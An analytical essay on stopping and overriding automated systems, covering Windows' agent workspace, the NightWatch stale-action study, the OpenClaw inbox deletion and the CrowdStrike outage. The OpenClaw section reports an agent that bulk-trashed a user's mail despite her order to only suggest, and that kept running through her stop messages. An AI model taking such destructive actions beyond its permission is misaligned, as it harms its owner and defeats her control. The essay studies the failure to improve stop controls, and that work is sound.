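### A second desktop on the same computer

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the agent workspace, a separate Windows session on the user's computer in which an agent works alongside the user on its own desktop, off the user's screen. In June 2026 Microsoft still described the workspace as a preview. It is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer. The main agent that uses the workspace is Copilot Actions, Microsoft's own computer-use agent.

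Each agent also has its own Windows account. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), this is a standard account without the user's identity, and everything Copilot Actions runs belongs to it. Windows can therefore distinguish the agent's programs from the user's, which should make them easier to pick out in Task Manager. Microsoft has also previewed policies that let a company's administrators switch the workspace off, and administrators can follow the agent accounts in the ordinary event logs.

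Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) gives sorting a Downloads folder as an example task. A woman who wants help with her letters attaches the folder that holds them and describes the job. Copilot creates its desktop, and Windows asks for her consent before the agent opens her files. Windows Central's *Microsoft is adding an 'experimental agentic features' toggle to Windows 11* reports that users can watch the agent work or minimise the window and do something else. Her own mouse and keyboard stay free throughout, so the agent's clicking and typing don't keep her from using the controls.

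When she notices the misfiled letters, she can review the agent's actions and take over the task, which Microsoft says users can do at any time. A list of actions would help her more here than in the other arrangements, because she may not have been watching. Microsoft also states as a principle that Windows should be able to verify agents' records against a tamper-evident log, in which any later change would show. A preview may not yet meet this principle.

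She can also revoke the agent's access to her files. Recent preview builds have a settings page for each agent with three choices: always allow, ask every time, or never allow. Microsoft says each choice applies to six folders together (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos), so if she allows access to the letters, she also allows access to her photographs. Under "never allow", Windows denies the agent's next request for the folders. Microsoft does not explain whether this interrupts an agent already partway through a batch of moves, so it is safer to end the session before changing the permission. Windows Central's *Microsoft just revealed how Windows 11 is evolving into an agentic OS* reports that users can shut the session down at a moment's notice.

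The agent has a separate screen and account, but it works on the user's actual letters. It has permission to read and write files in those six folders, so a letter it moves on its own desktop also moves on hers, and closing the workspace does not move it back. Both can work at the same time, so she might rename a letter while the agent is still using a list with the old name. Microsoft's documents do not describe how the agent resumes after a takeover or what information it receives about her changes.

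In the early builds, Windows would not go to sleep while Copilot had an active conversation. On shutdown, it could warn the owner that someone else was still using the PC and might lose unsaved work, when the other user was actually the agent. An owner who believed the warning might have left the computer running. Microsoft's workaround was to close the conversation or quit Copilot first.

### Resuming with an outdated picture

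An agent decides what to do from a screenshot, and the screen may change before it acts. Suppose it plans to drag the third row in a list of letters to the insurance folder. The user takes over and removes the first letter, so the rows below it move up by one. If the agent then still drags the third row, it files the wrong letter.

The screen can also change without a person's involvement, because pages load and pop-ups appear while the model is reasoning. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. It defines a stale action as one that was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid when the program carries it out. The definition excludes actions that were wrong from the start, such as filing an insurance letter under tax.

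Their remedy, published in November 2026, is a program called NightWatch. It sits between an unchanged agent and the screen, and its main part is a small AI model that watches the screen ten times a second. When enough pixels change, the small model answers fixed questions, for example whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the button the agent wants to click is still in the same place. It gives each answer a probability, and simple rules compare the probabilities with thresholds. The rules can intervene at three moments:

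- While the agent is reasoning, NightWatch cancels the reasoning if a new dialog, error or page appears with a probability of at least 0.5. The agent starts again from the current screen.
- Just before the agent acts, NightWatch discards the action if the target has moved, changed or disappeared behind something, with a probability of at least 0.8.
- After the action, it wakes the agent as soon as the screen has settled. Ordinary agents wait for a fixed time, which in the official OSWorld scripts ranges from 0 to 10 seconds.

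In one test, the agent had to click a cyan swatch. The swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to respond, so the click would have landed on an orange one. NightWatch discarded the click, and the agent chose the right swatch on its next attempt. NightWatch's small model cannot choose actions, so its mistakes can delay the agent or let a stale click through, but they never add a click.

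Su and colleagues ran 100 OSWorld tasks three times each, with and without NightWatch. With the larger of the two agents they tried, they obtained these results:

| Measure | Ordinary loop | With NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Total time per task | 666 s | 615 s |
| Time per task outside the model's reasoning | 197 s | 133 s |
| Steps on which the screen changed before the action | 17.4% | 8.3% |
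| Targeted actions whose own target had changed | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The time saving is the firmest result and held for both agents. The gain in completed tasks is smaller than the variation between runs. The last two rows differ so much because the second-to-last row counts any significant change on the screen, and most of these changes don't interfere with the planned click. NightWatch discarded only 0.03 actions per task on these fairly calm desktop tasks.

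The step that discards actions was needed more often on 49 web tasks with live dashboards, games and similar moving pages. Without it, the target had changed before 15.9% of targeted actions, compared with 3.6% for the full program. The share of tasks completed rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with the larger agent and stayed at 34.7% with the smaller one. I would treat that rise as weak evidence.

The researchers also rebuilt the ordinary fixed wait inside their own controller and ran it separately, where it completed only 33.3% of the tasks. The original and rebuilt versions use much the same method, yet their results differed by more than NightWatch's gain.

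NightWatch doesn't make the agent reason faster. On 21 of the 49 web tasks, every run failed both with and without it. The agent spent about 9 seconds per step producing answers on these tasks, and the screen often changed again in that time.

No test involved a person taking over. NightWatch would probably catch the drag aimed at the wrong row, since its questions cover a target that has moved. It would help less with changes that aren't visible on the screen. If the woman moves five letters to the insurance folder and then returns to the window where the agent left off, the agent's history still shows that it filed those five under tax. It may look for them there, report a wrong total or move them back.

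Joshi's rule that the model should receive an accurate account of what ran should also cover what the person did. Until products provide that account, the user can type a list of her changes and have the agent reread the folders before it moves anything. Researchers have interrupted agents to test a separate question, how well they adapt to a changed instruction.

### The arrangements against the four questions

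An asterisk marks a maker's claim that has no independent test behind it.

| Question | Shared desktop (Claude) | Remote browser (ChatGPT Work) | Separate session (Windows agent workspace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the command arrive? | Escape works from any window* | She requests a takeover link in the chat*; MacStories sometimes found the takeover screen frozen | Her mouse and keyboard stay free, and she can take over at any time* |
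| Does it bind the layer? | Escape aborts the current screen action at once*; the effect on background commands is unclear | The takeover request depends on the model's response; closing the laptop does not stop the task | Windows denies the agent's next request for her folders*; the effect on a batch already running is unclear |
| Does the person know when to give it? | She can watch the screen, but background windows make errors easier to miss | She can follow progress in the conversation, and ChatGPT requests confirmation for consequential actions* | She can watch the second desktop or review the actions taken* |
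| What remains to be repaired? | Moved files stay moved, and the old session keeps the lock until it exits | Moves in the storage account remain, and the browser stays signed in until the session expires or she clears it | Her real files stay moved, and the agent keeps any standing permission until she changes it |

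## The OpenClaw inbox deletion of February 2026

The stop and takeover controls of desktop agents are mostly designed for a person sitting at the computer. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, could reach her agent only through a chat on her phone while the agent, OpenClaw, was emptying her inbox from her Mac mini. She sent several messages telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and ended it there. OpenClaw's code is public, so anyone can check how it handled messages like hers.

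Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Yue's posts and screenshots on X. TechCrunch could not independently verify them, according to AIChief's paraphrase of its report, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real. Although this is one person's account, there is little reason to doubt its outline, because it embarrassed her and fits the program's code.

### The sequence of events

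For weeks, Yue had OpenClaw tidy a small practice inbox, which she called her "toy inbox", and it worked well. Then she pointed it at her real one. In the instruction Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she told the agent to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, ending with "don't action until I tell you to". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts. If so, it was already moving mail when she wrote "too", which extended the job to an inbox where it should only make suggestions.

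The agent posted each command it ran, along with the model's comments, in the chat. One comment began "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and exempted only messages on a keep list. Another was a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.

At 6:00 PM, Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She then ran to the Mac mini. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host". At least two minutes passed between her first order and her last, not counting her run to the computer. In terms of the earlier delay formula, she probably lost more emails while trying to send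 the command than while deciding to give it.

Reports disagree about how many emails Yue lost. TechBriefly (2026) gives more than 200. The agent told Yue afterwards that it had trashed and archived "hundreds". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that thousands vanished, and Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford saying that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. "Hundreds" is the best-supported figure because it comes from the conversation itself, though a model's summary of its own actions can be wrong and this one counts archived and trashed messages together. Much of the damage was probably reversible, because archived mail still exists and Gmail, which the agent's commands addressed, normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

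### How the instruction may have been lost

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In this case, the window had to hold the conversation, the results of every command and the emails the agent was reading. When the window fills up, the program replaces older material with a summary that leaves out some details. This step is called compaction. Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that her instruction was lost in the process.

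Invented figures show why the practice inbox could not have revealed this problem. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes) and an average email takes 400. A practice inbox of 100 emails uses 40,000 tokens, so compaction never happens, and the trial tests how well the agent sorts mail but not whether it retains a restriction during a long job, however many weeks the trial lasts. Reading 5,000 emails takes 2 million tokens, enough to fill the window about ten times. If each summary has a 95% chance of preserving the instruction, the instruction has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving all ten.

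Compaction is Yue's explanation and has not been established as the cause. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files. In a reply quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said that she might have missed something and had not worked that part out. AIChief gives a different explanation, that the agent fell back on its instructions from the practice inbox. Both could be true, because a summary that dropped the new restriction could have kept the old task.

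The agent's explanation does not establish whether the instruction was in its context during the deletions. Yue asked whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, and it answered that it did and had violated the rule. But her question repeated the rule, so the model could have given that answer either way.

The agent also reported having written a permanent rule into MEMORY.md, its notes file, to show a plan and get explicit approval before any bulk operation. Tom's Hardware explains that the contents of this file effectively survive compaction, unlike an instruction given in chat. This helps prevent the agent from forgetting the rule, but the rule still works only if the model follows it. Pirch and colleagues found the same weakness in other safety instructions of this kind.

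Limited permissions would have been stronger protection. An agent that only makes suggestions needs to read mail, not move it, and Google offers programs read-only access to Gmail. If the agent had had only that access, the mail server would have refused its first command to trash a message, regardless of which instructions remained in the model's context. Yue would have had to grant wider access after approving the suggestions. That extra step is probably worthwhile for a real inbox, though it would be a nuisance for a practice one.

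### Why the stop messages failed

OpenClaw already had a way to abort a run without involving the model. Its gateway, the part of the program that receives chat messages, checked each message first. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the code change that followed the incident, shows both the old test and the new one. In the old test, the gateway removed spaces from both ends of a message, converted it to lower case and cancelled the run if the result was /stop or exactly one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. The project's documentation called this aborting "out-of-band", which is correct as far as the model is concerned, although the gateway still had to recognise the words.

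None of Yue's messages matched. The old code changed "STOP OPENCLAW" to "stop openclaw", which does not equal "stop". Even "stop!" would have failed, because the code did not strip punctuation. The table shows the results of running the old test and its two successors on her messages.

| Time | Message | Before the fix | First version of the fix | Release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 PM | a question about what it was doing | no match | no match | no match |
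| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" | no match | no match | aborts |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" | no match | aborts | aborts |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" | no match | aborts | aborts |

The explanation that this mismatch kept the agent running is inferred from the code, and it assumes that Yue's copy used this version of the test and that her messages reached the gateway. The maintainers have not publicly confirmed the cause, but their later actions are consistent with it. The first fix added two of her messages almost word for word. According to Intelligibberish (2026), a small site reporting second-hand, OpenClaw's creator Peter Steinberger suggested that she use /stop. Someone replying on X, quoted by PC Gamer, told her that "stop" alone would have aborted the run, and that she should repeat it if several tasks were queued. The magazine found it odd that she never tried the word by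 itself.

Her wording is less odd given that the agent was posting its commands in the same chat where she typed, so she seemed to be talking to it. People who talk to a misbehaving assistant tend to say what it should stop doing, or call it by name. The gateway instead responded to a word sent by itself, and none of the messages shown in her screenshot indicated this.

OpenClaw treated a message that failed the test as ordinary chat and added it to a queue. In notes that were online in March 2026, a user writing as OpenClaw Optimization said the default queue setting, "collect", held every incoming message until the agent's current turn had finished. If Yue had that setting, the model received none of her orders while it was deleting her mail. Headlines that described the agent as ignoring her would then be wrong about the cause. A better-behaved model would also have kept deleting, because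 the program was holding back her messages.

### The repair

The developers reacted within about two days. Their first change expanded the list from six words to twenty phrases, including "stop openclaw", "stop the agent" and "please stop". It also made the software ignore punctuation at the end, so that "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" would work.

Before this change, the automated tests required the program to reject "stop please" as an abort command, so the narrow matching was deliberate. The new version accepted "stop please", but a new test required it to reject "do not do that", which was Yue's first attempt to stop the agent.

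The published release reversed that decision. In its notes for version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) lists "do not do that" as a stop phrase when it is the whole message, and adds stop words in nine other languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. A beta version with the same notes was out by 25 February. The developers kept what they call "strict standalone matching", so a stop phrase inside a longer sentence still has no special effect.

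By late 2026, the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* had changed again, adding "halt" and dropping "wait". Someone who learned the original six words and types "wait" may now be sending an ordinary message. The documented English phrases also don't include "cancel" or "stop deleting my emails", and many people in Yue's position would type something close to the second.

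### The cost of each matching error

The release notes don't explain why strict matching stayed, but the likely reason is that people also use the word "stop" when they talk about the work itself. An owner might write "stop when you reach January", or ask for a reply telling a salesman to stop calling. If any message containing the word aborted the run, instructions like these would abort it by mistake.

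If OpenClaw stops when the user didn't ask it to, the user has to restart the run, and a task may be left half done. The abort also clears the session's queued messages and ends any helper agents that the run had started. A missed stop request lets a harmful run continue, and the harm grows with every action until the user finds another way to stop it.

Suppose a user sends 1,000 messages a year while the agent is working. Thirty mention "stop" in connection with the task. Another three are emergencies phrased in words that aren't on the list, and two of those contain "stop". Compared with strict matching, a rule that aborts on any mention of "stop" catches those two emergencies but wrecks 30 runs. If each wrecked run wastes ten minutes, the user loses 300 minutes a year, so the rule is worthwhile only if each emergency caught saves at least 150 minutes of repair. Strict matching is the better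 choice for someone who mostly has an agent look up train times, but it may not be for someone who gives the agent her mailbox.

The gateway could instead pause the run whenever a message might be a request to stop, and ask the user whether to end it or continue. If answering takes 15 seconds, the 30 false alarms would take up seven and a half minutes a year, and each emergency caught would need to save only about four minutes to make up for them. Pausing would work best between commands, because a command already running on a mail server might not pause cleanly. Any rule based on the word "stop" would still have missed Yue's "Do not do that", though it would have caught the messages of 6:02 and 6:03 that began a minute later.

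### What an ordinary message does now

OpenClaw has since improved how it handles messages that do not match. By the end of May 2026, OpenClaw's *Command queue* listed the default queue mode as "steer", which passes a message to the model while the run is still in progress. If a user writes "stop deleting my emails" during a run, what happens depends on the queue mode.

| Queue mode | What happens to the message | Effect on the deletions |
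|---|---|---|
| collect | waits until the run ends, then joins other waiting messages in one new turn | none |
| followup | waits until the run ends, then gets a turn of its own | none |
| steer (default) | reaches the model once the commands under way have finished | the model decides whether to continue |
| interrupt | aborts the run and starts a new one with this message | the program ends the run |

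Steering is much better than collecting, but it doesn't stop work already under way. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* sets out the order of events. Suppose the model requests five commands in sequence, each of which trashes 100 emails in 20 seconds, and the owner's message arrives during the second. That command finishes, the program skips the other three, and the model reads the message after 200 emails have been trashed. If the model had requested the five commands in parallel, all of them would run and trash 500 emails. If it had used a single command that loops until everything old is gone, as the comment in Yue's screenshot suggests, it wouldn't read the message until the whole loop finished. The documentation sets no default time limit on that wait.

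The model then has to act on what it reads. OpenClaw warns that a request to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the work has stopped. It directs users to the stop commands, which use a separate cancellation path and report what happened.

OpenClaw's browser-based control panel now also has a "Send now" link beneath a waiting message. Clicking it interrupts any running commands that can be interrupted safely, then immediately delivers the message. The link does not appear for commands that the agent has explicitly put in the background. If the agent is waiting on such a command, an interruption ends the wait but leaves the command running.

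Background commands are the largest remaining gap. According to the documentation, the user kills one by asking the agent to run a kill instruction with the right session number. She therefore depends on the model to end a process that the model started, and her request may have to wait in the queue first. This is a reasonable way to clear up a forgotten download, but a poor way to stop a script that is trashing mail when the model has lost track of its instructions. Release notes from July 2026 describe a control panel page where authorised users can cancel running background tasks, but do not specify whether these include shell commands.

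The interrupt mode comes closest to what Yue needed. It would have aborted the run when she asked her question at 6:00, before she had decided that anything was wrong. But every passing comment would also abort the run, so few people would want this mode for long jobs. It could make sense for the first day with a new mailbox.

### A stop that needs no interpretation

A longer list of stop phrases makes a missed stop less likely, but the gateway still has to determine whether a sentence is a command. A dedicated stop button avoids that problem. OpenClaw had one in its control panel in February, but Yue appears to have been using a messaging app, where there was only a text box. An agent that people run by phone needs a stop control on the phone, preferably in the chat where they watch it work. Some messaging services let a program attach buttons to its messages, so each command the agent posts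 could include a stop button.

The stop button also has to work when other parts of the system have failed. OpenClaw's gateway both runs the agent and carries out the abort, so if the gateway freezes, the abort does too. A small separate program on the same computer could receive the stop signal and end the gateway through the operating system, which would follow the general advice to put stops outside the agent's reasoning. Yue did the same thing by hand when she killed the processes on the Mac mini. If she had set up remote access, she could have done it from her phone, though typing terminal commands on a phone is slow. She could also have removed the agent's permission in her Google account, which would have blocked the deletions at the mail server even if she couldn't reach the Mac mini.

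Ending the gateway may not end everything it started. AllThings.How's *How to Stop the OpenClaw Gateway Safely* recommends the program's own shutdown command and warns that killing the gateway the wrong way can leave helper agents running without a parent process. To end a run completely, a stop control therefore needs a list of every process the run has started, including background processes, and has to end each one. It should then report the result from the operating system's process list rather than from the model.

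A halt should also be easy to reverse. Yue used her first message to ask for an explanation while the deletions continued. If one tap could have resumed the run, she could have halted the agent first and asked afterwards.

Finally, the agent has to stay stopped until its owner restarts it. On a machine set up to relaunch OpenClaw automatically, killing the processes might stop it for only a few seconds, and the restarted agent could find the unfinished cleanup in its notes.

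## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, Falcon, a security product made by the American company CrowdStrike, caused about 8.5 million Windows computers to crash. People had to bypass Falcon before they could use the machines at all. Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on each computer, is a vetting layer because it monitors what programs do and blocks what looks like an attack.

The outage resulted from faults in a content update, which is a file of detection rules, and in the interpreter, the part of the Falcon sensor that reads such files. Falcon also uses machine learning, but no learned model caused the outage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the detection rules as separate from the sensor's AI models. The case is relevant here because any software in the sensor's position, with or without a model, could have brought the computers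 down in the same way.

### What the sensor does in the kernel

The sensor's main driver runs in the kernel and registers with Windows to be notified of events, such as a program starting or a file changing on the disk. The driver loads early in startup because some malware starts before any ordinary program, and a sensor that loaded later would miss it.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives tamper resistance as another reason to accept the risk of a crash in the kernel. Security companies want their software to keep running even when an attacker or a dishonest employee has administrator rights. In July 2024, however, the sensor's legitimate owners needed to get past it.

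### Twenty values for 21 fields

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which added a new type of rule for attacks that use named pipes, channels through which Windows programs pass data to each other. The new rule type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor code gave the interpreter only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm while every rule accepted any value in the 21st field, because the interpreter did not read that field. CrowdStrike's automated tests used such rules, as did the four rule sets it sent to customers in March and April. On 19 July it sent two more, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's validator had checked the update against the definition, which had 21 fields, and not against the code that supplied 20 values.

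Each computer that received the file crashed at the next relevant notice from Windows. The interpreter read the memory just past the 20th value and used the unrelated number there as the address of a piece of text. The code checked that the number wasn't zero, but not that it belonged to the list. The address was invalid, and Windows shuts down with a blue error screen when kernel code reads from an invalid address. CrowdStrike added the missing check on 25 July.

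### The timeline and the recovery figures

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The only computers at risk were Windows machines that had sensor version 7.11 or later and received the file during those 78 minutes.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 devices for each minute the update was available. Microsoft attributes the wide economic effects of such a small share to CrowdStrike's use by companies that run critical services.

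CrowdStrike took little over an hour to withdraw the update, but getting the machines back online took days. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of the previous week's level by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so by 29 July it was nearly within its usual range.

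These percentages make the recovery look somewhat faster than it was, because they cover all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. For example, if half of the machines had crashed and 3% of all sensors were still offline on 24 July, five days after the update, then 6% of the sensors on crashed machines would still have been offline.

### The bypass by hand

Two parts of Windows made a repair possible. The Windows Recovery Environment is a small separate system for repairs that can start when Windows itself cannot. Safe Mode starts Windows with only a basic set of drivers, so CrowdStrike's driver stays out of the way. Microsoft's *KB5042421*, a support article, set out the procedure:

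1. Hold the power button for ten seconds to turn the computer off, then turn it on again.
2. On the sign-in screen, hold Shift while choosing Restart. This opens the recovery menu.
3. Choose Troubleshoot, then Advanced options, then Startup Settings, and enable Safe Mode.
4. Restart, and enter the disk-encryption key if the computer asks for it.
5. Press F4, or F11 on some machines, to enter Safe Mode.
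6. Open a command window, go to the CrowdStrike folder among the Windows drivers, and delete every file whose name begins with "C-00000291" and ends in ".sys".
7. Restart normally.

Deleting one file is easy for a technician, but most people have never opened a command window. The error codes on the blue screen, 0x50 or 0x7E, didn't identify the file to delete, so users had to learn the procedure elsewhere while their computers were unusable.

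The fourth step caused much of the trouble. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, normally unlocks the disk automatically. When the computer starts in an unusual way, BitLocker may require a long recovery key, because a thief might be trying to get at the data. Microsoft told people to open a web page on their phone, sign in with their work account, find the computer in a list and copy the key from the phone. That worked only if the company had stored its keys there and the employee could still sign in. A company that kept its keys on a Windows server running the same sensor might have had to repair that server first.

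Microsoft also suggested System Restore, which returns Windows to an earlier state without touching personal files. The restore could take 15 minutes and could require the same key. Microsoft later released a USB tool that automated part of the repair, but someone still had to carry it to each computer.

### Why withdrawing the update was not enough

The sensor writes its rule files to the computer's disk, so a computer that had received the faulty file could keep crashing without a connection to CrowdStrike's servers. Each time it started, it loaded the driver, read the file and crashed again. When CrowdStrike withdrew the file, this protected computers that had not yet received it, but a crashed computer had to stay running long enough to connect to the network and download the corrected version.

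Some customers told Microsoft that they had recovered machines by restarting them several times. This probably worked because the sensor occasionally downloaded the corrected file before its interpreter reached the faulty one. If each restart had a 10% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration, 15 restarts would recover about 79% of machines. Repeated restarts are worth trying on one laptop because they require no recovery key or technical skill, but they are too unreliable to plan a hospital's recovery around.

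Companies could not use their usual remote repair tools, because those tools run inside Windows and need it to start. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that the workaround was simple but had to be applied by hand on every computer unless the administrator could find a way to automate it. The speed of recovery therefore depended on how many people could work on the machines in person. If a company has 2,000 crashed computers and ten technicians, and each repair takes 15 minutes, the work takes 50 hours. If finding and typing the encryption key adds five minutes per machine, it takes about 67 hours, not counting travel between offices.

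Virtual machines in data centres were easier to repair in principle, because an operator can reach a virtual machine's disk from outside without starting the machine. CrowdStrike helped Microsoft develop a way to speed up the repair across Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An operator can do the same with an information screen high on an airport wall only if its owner has installed the means for outside access in advance.

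### Updates in stages

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to volunteers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released new rule files without these precautions because it wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. A customer who had stayed one version behind could therefore still receive the faulty file within minutes.

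In August 2024, CrowdStrike reported that it had begun sending each new rule set to a small group of machines first, and to larger groups only after a period of observation. Customers can also choose when and where they receive rule files, so a hospital could send them to its office computers first and to its wards a day later. Microsoft says that it and the antivirus companies in its partner programme now define and follow common practices for safe deployment.

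If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines, and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before moving on, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A computer that crashes during startup may send no report, so the people watching the rollout need to treat missing reports as a warning sign. Delay would also leave the hospital's wards without protection against a new attack for the extra day.

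### Recovery over the network

Microsoft's main answer to the bottleneck is quick machine recovery, a Windows 11 feature that lets the recovery environment fetch a repair from the internet when Windows won't start. Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives admins one policy to manage Windows patches and fixes* (2026) describes how it worked in November 2026. After two failed starts in a row, the computer opens the recovery environment, connects to the network and looks for a fix from Microsoft. If there is one, the computer downloads and applies it, then restarts.

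The 2,000 computers in the example could all repair themselves at the same time. The recovery time would then depend mostly on how quickly Microsoft could prepare a fix, and much less on the number of technicians.

Microsoft's technical guide, *Quick machine recovery*, calls the feature "best-effort" and lists several limits. It works over a cable or over Wi-Fi with a shared password, so it can't use the many company Wi-Fi networks where each employee signs in individually. It is on by default for home users but off on computers managed by an organisation, the kind that suffered most of the 2024 damage. According to Help Net Security, companies that turn it on must also approve each fix by hand unless they choose automatic approval. With manual approval, one decision can cover thousands of machines, but an administrator who is asleep when an outage begins could delay repairs across the whole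 company.

Microsoft's guide doesn't mention whether an encrypted computer might need its key entered before a fix can be applied. If so, someone would again have to visit each machine, so a company should check this in advance. Microsoft offers a test mode that simulates a crash, but only on computers enrolled in its programme for early versions of Windows.

People can also start quick machine recovery themselves from the recovery menu, as Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* explains. This is much better for an ordinary user than typing commands in Safe Mode.

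Microsoft has added ways to recover a computer without a fix for the specific fault. The 2026 version of Windows 11 includes a feature that returns apps, settings and personal files to the most recent automatic restore point, according to Mynavi News' *Windows 11 26H2で何が変わる* (2026). Unlike the older System Restore, it reverts personal files too, so a user may lose work saved since the restore point.

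### Moving security software out of the kernel

The deeper change would be to move the code most likely to fail out of the kernel. Microsoft argued in July 2024 that this was already partly possible. A security product could keep a small component in the kernel to collect data and block actions, while an ordinary process did complicated work such as reading rule files. If that process crashed, Windows could restart it. CrowdStrike replied in its analysis that Windows still needed significant work before a strong product could run without any kernel driver.

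On 17 November 2026, Microsoft released the Windows endpoint security platform for general use. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) explains that Windows itself now intercepts activity involving files, processes, the registry (the Windows database of settings) and other system objects, and notifies the security product. The product runs outside the kernel and can have Windows block an action. Windows has recovery mechanisms meant to restore the system if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

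With this design, a mistake like the one in July 2024 would probably crash the security product and leave Windows running. The computer would then fail open, running without that product's protection until the product restarted, unless Windows blocked actions in the meantime. For most office computers, a few unprotected seconds are clearly better than days out of service. A bank might disagree if an attacker learned to cause the crash.

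Few products had moved by late 2026. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to support the platform in the last quarter of the year, CrowdStrike in the first quarter of 2027, and several others in the first half of 2027. Support in Microsoft's own Defender was due only as a preview in early 2027. CrowdStrike said the platform would "augment" its protection in the kernel, which suggests its driver will stay there.

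IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that Microsoft has not banned security drivers from the kernel, and that the new platform limits the effects of failures but does not eliminate them. A security product outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the computer down or enforce a wrong rule. If a rule mistakenly blocked a file that Windows needs to start, the result could resemble the July 2024 outage, and getting computers running again would depend on the recovery mechanisms. The article also observes that security companies lose some independence because they have to rely on a component that Microsoft controls. Microsoft competes with them through Defender, so their reluctance to give up their own drivers may be commercial as well as technical.

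### Who should be able to skip the sensor

The steps that repaired computers in 2024 could also help an attacker, because anyone who can start a computer in Safe Mode and unlock its disk can delete CrowdStrike's driver as easily as the faulty file. If Windows let every user skip the sensor by pressing one key at startup, repairs would have taken a minute, but the sensor would mainly protect against people who didn't know about the key.

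Disk encryption protects data from thieves, but its recovery key also slows the owner down. Suppose the company with 2,000 computers suffers an outage like this once in ten years. At five minutes per machine, entering the keys takes 167 hours of work per outage, or about 17 hours a year. If the company also loses ten laptops a year to theft, giving up encryption would save those 17 hours but expose the data on ten disks every year, which few companies would accept.

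Keeping BitLocker recovery keys within reach makes recovery easier, and the need for them has continued since the outage. @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026) reports that an update to the certificates that protect the Windows startup process unexpectedly sent some computers into BitLocker recovery, and advises people to check and back up their key before installing updates. A company could usefully practice by having an employee retrieve a key with only a phone while the company's servers are unavailable.

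A bypass can also be safer if it disables less. Deleting the faulty rule file left the sensor in place, so the computer restarted with its protection, whereas removing the driver would have left it without that protection. A sensor could even do something similar automatically, by returning to its previous rule file after two failed starts. An attacker might then cause crashes to force a return to the older rules, but the computer would still be much better protected than with no sensor.

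The person at the keyboard can start quick machine recovery, but Microsoft decides what the fix changes, so a thief cannot use it to remove the sensor. This also gives the owner less control. Microsoft prepares fixes for widespread problems, so if a driver stops only her computer from starting, she will probably still need Safe Mode and her encryption key.

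## Automated defences that lock out the user

A security layer can lock someone out even when it is working as designed. CrowdStrike's driver failed and crashed whole computers, but other defences block one person's access when they classify the activity on her account or laptop as an attacker's. If that classification is wrong, the rightful owner has to regain control from the software.

Microsoft Defender, which many organisations use to protect their computers, accounts and email, has a feature of this kind called automatic attack disruption. It is on by default, according to Appel, who blogs about Defender.

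### How Defender decides

Defender gathers signals from computers, user accounts, email, collaboration tools and online applications, and groups related signals into a single incident. Microsoft says Defender uses several kinds of model, including neural networks, decision trees and small language models. Defender then identifies the accounts and devices the attacker controls and acts against them.

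A single alert would be a poor basis for locking a user out. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, cite a four-year study of security centres that received 24,000 to 134,000 network alerts a day, 0.01% of which related to real attacks. At that rate, the odds that an alert is genuine are 1 to 9,999. To be 99% sure of an attack, a system needs odds of 99 to 1, so it would need further evidence that is about 990,000 times as likely in an attack as in ordinary work.

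Two signals that are each 1,000 times more likely in an attack than in normal use would be enough if they were independent. But if an administrator's unusual script sets off both, the second signal adds almost no evidence, and the chance of a real attack is only about 9%.

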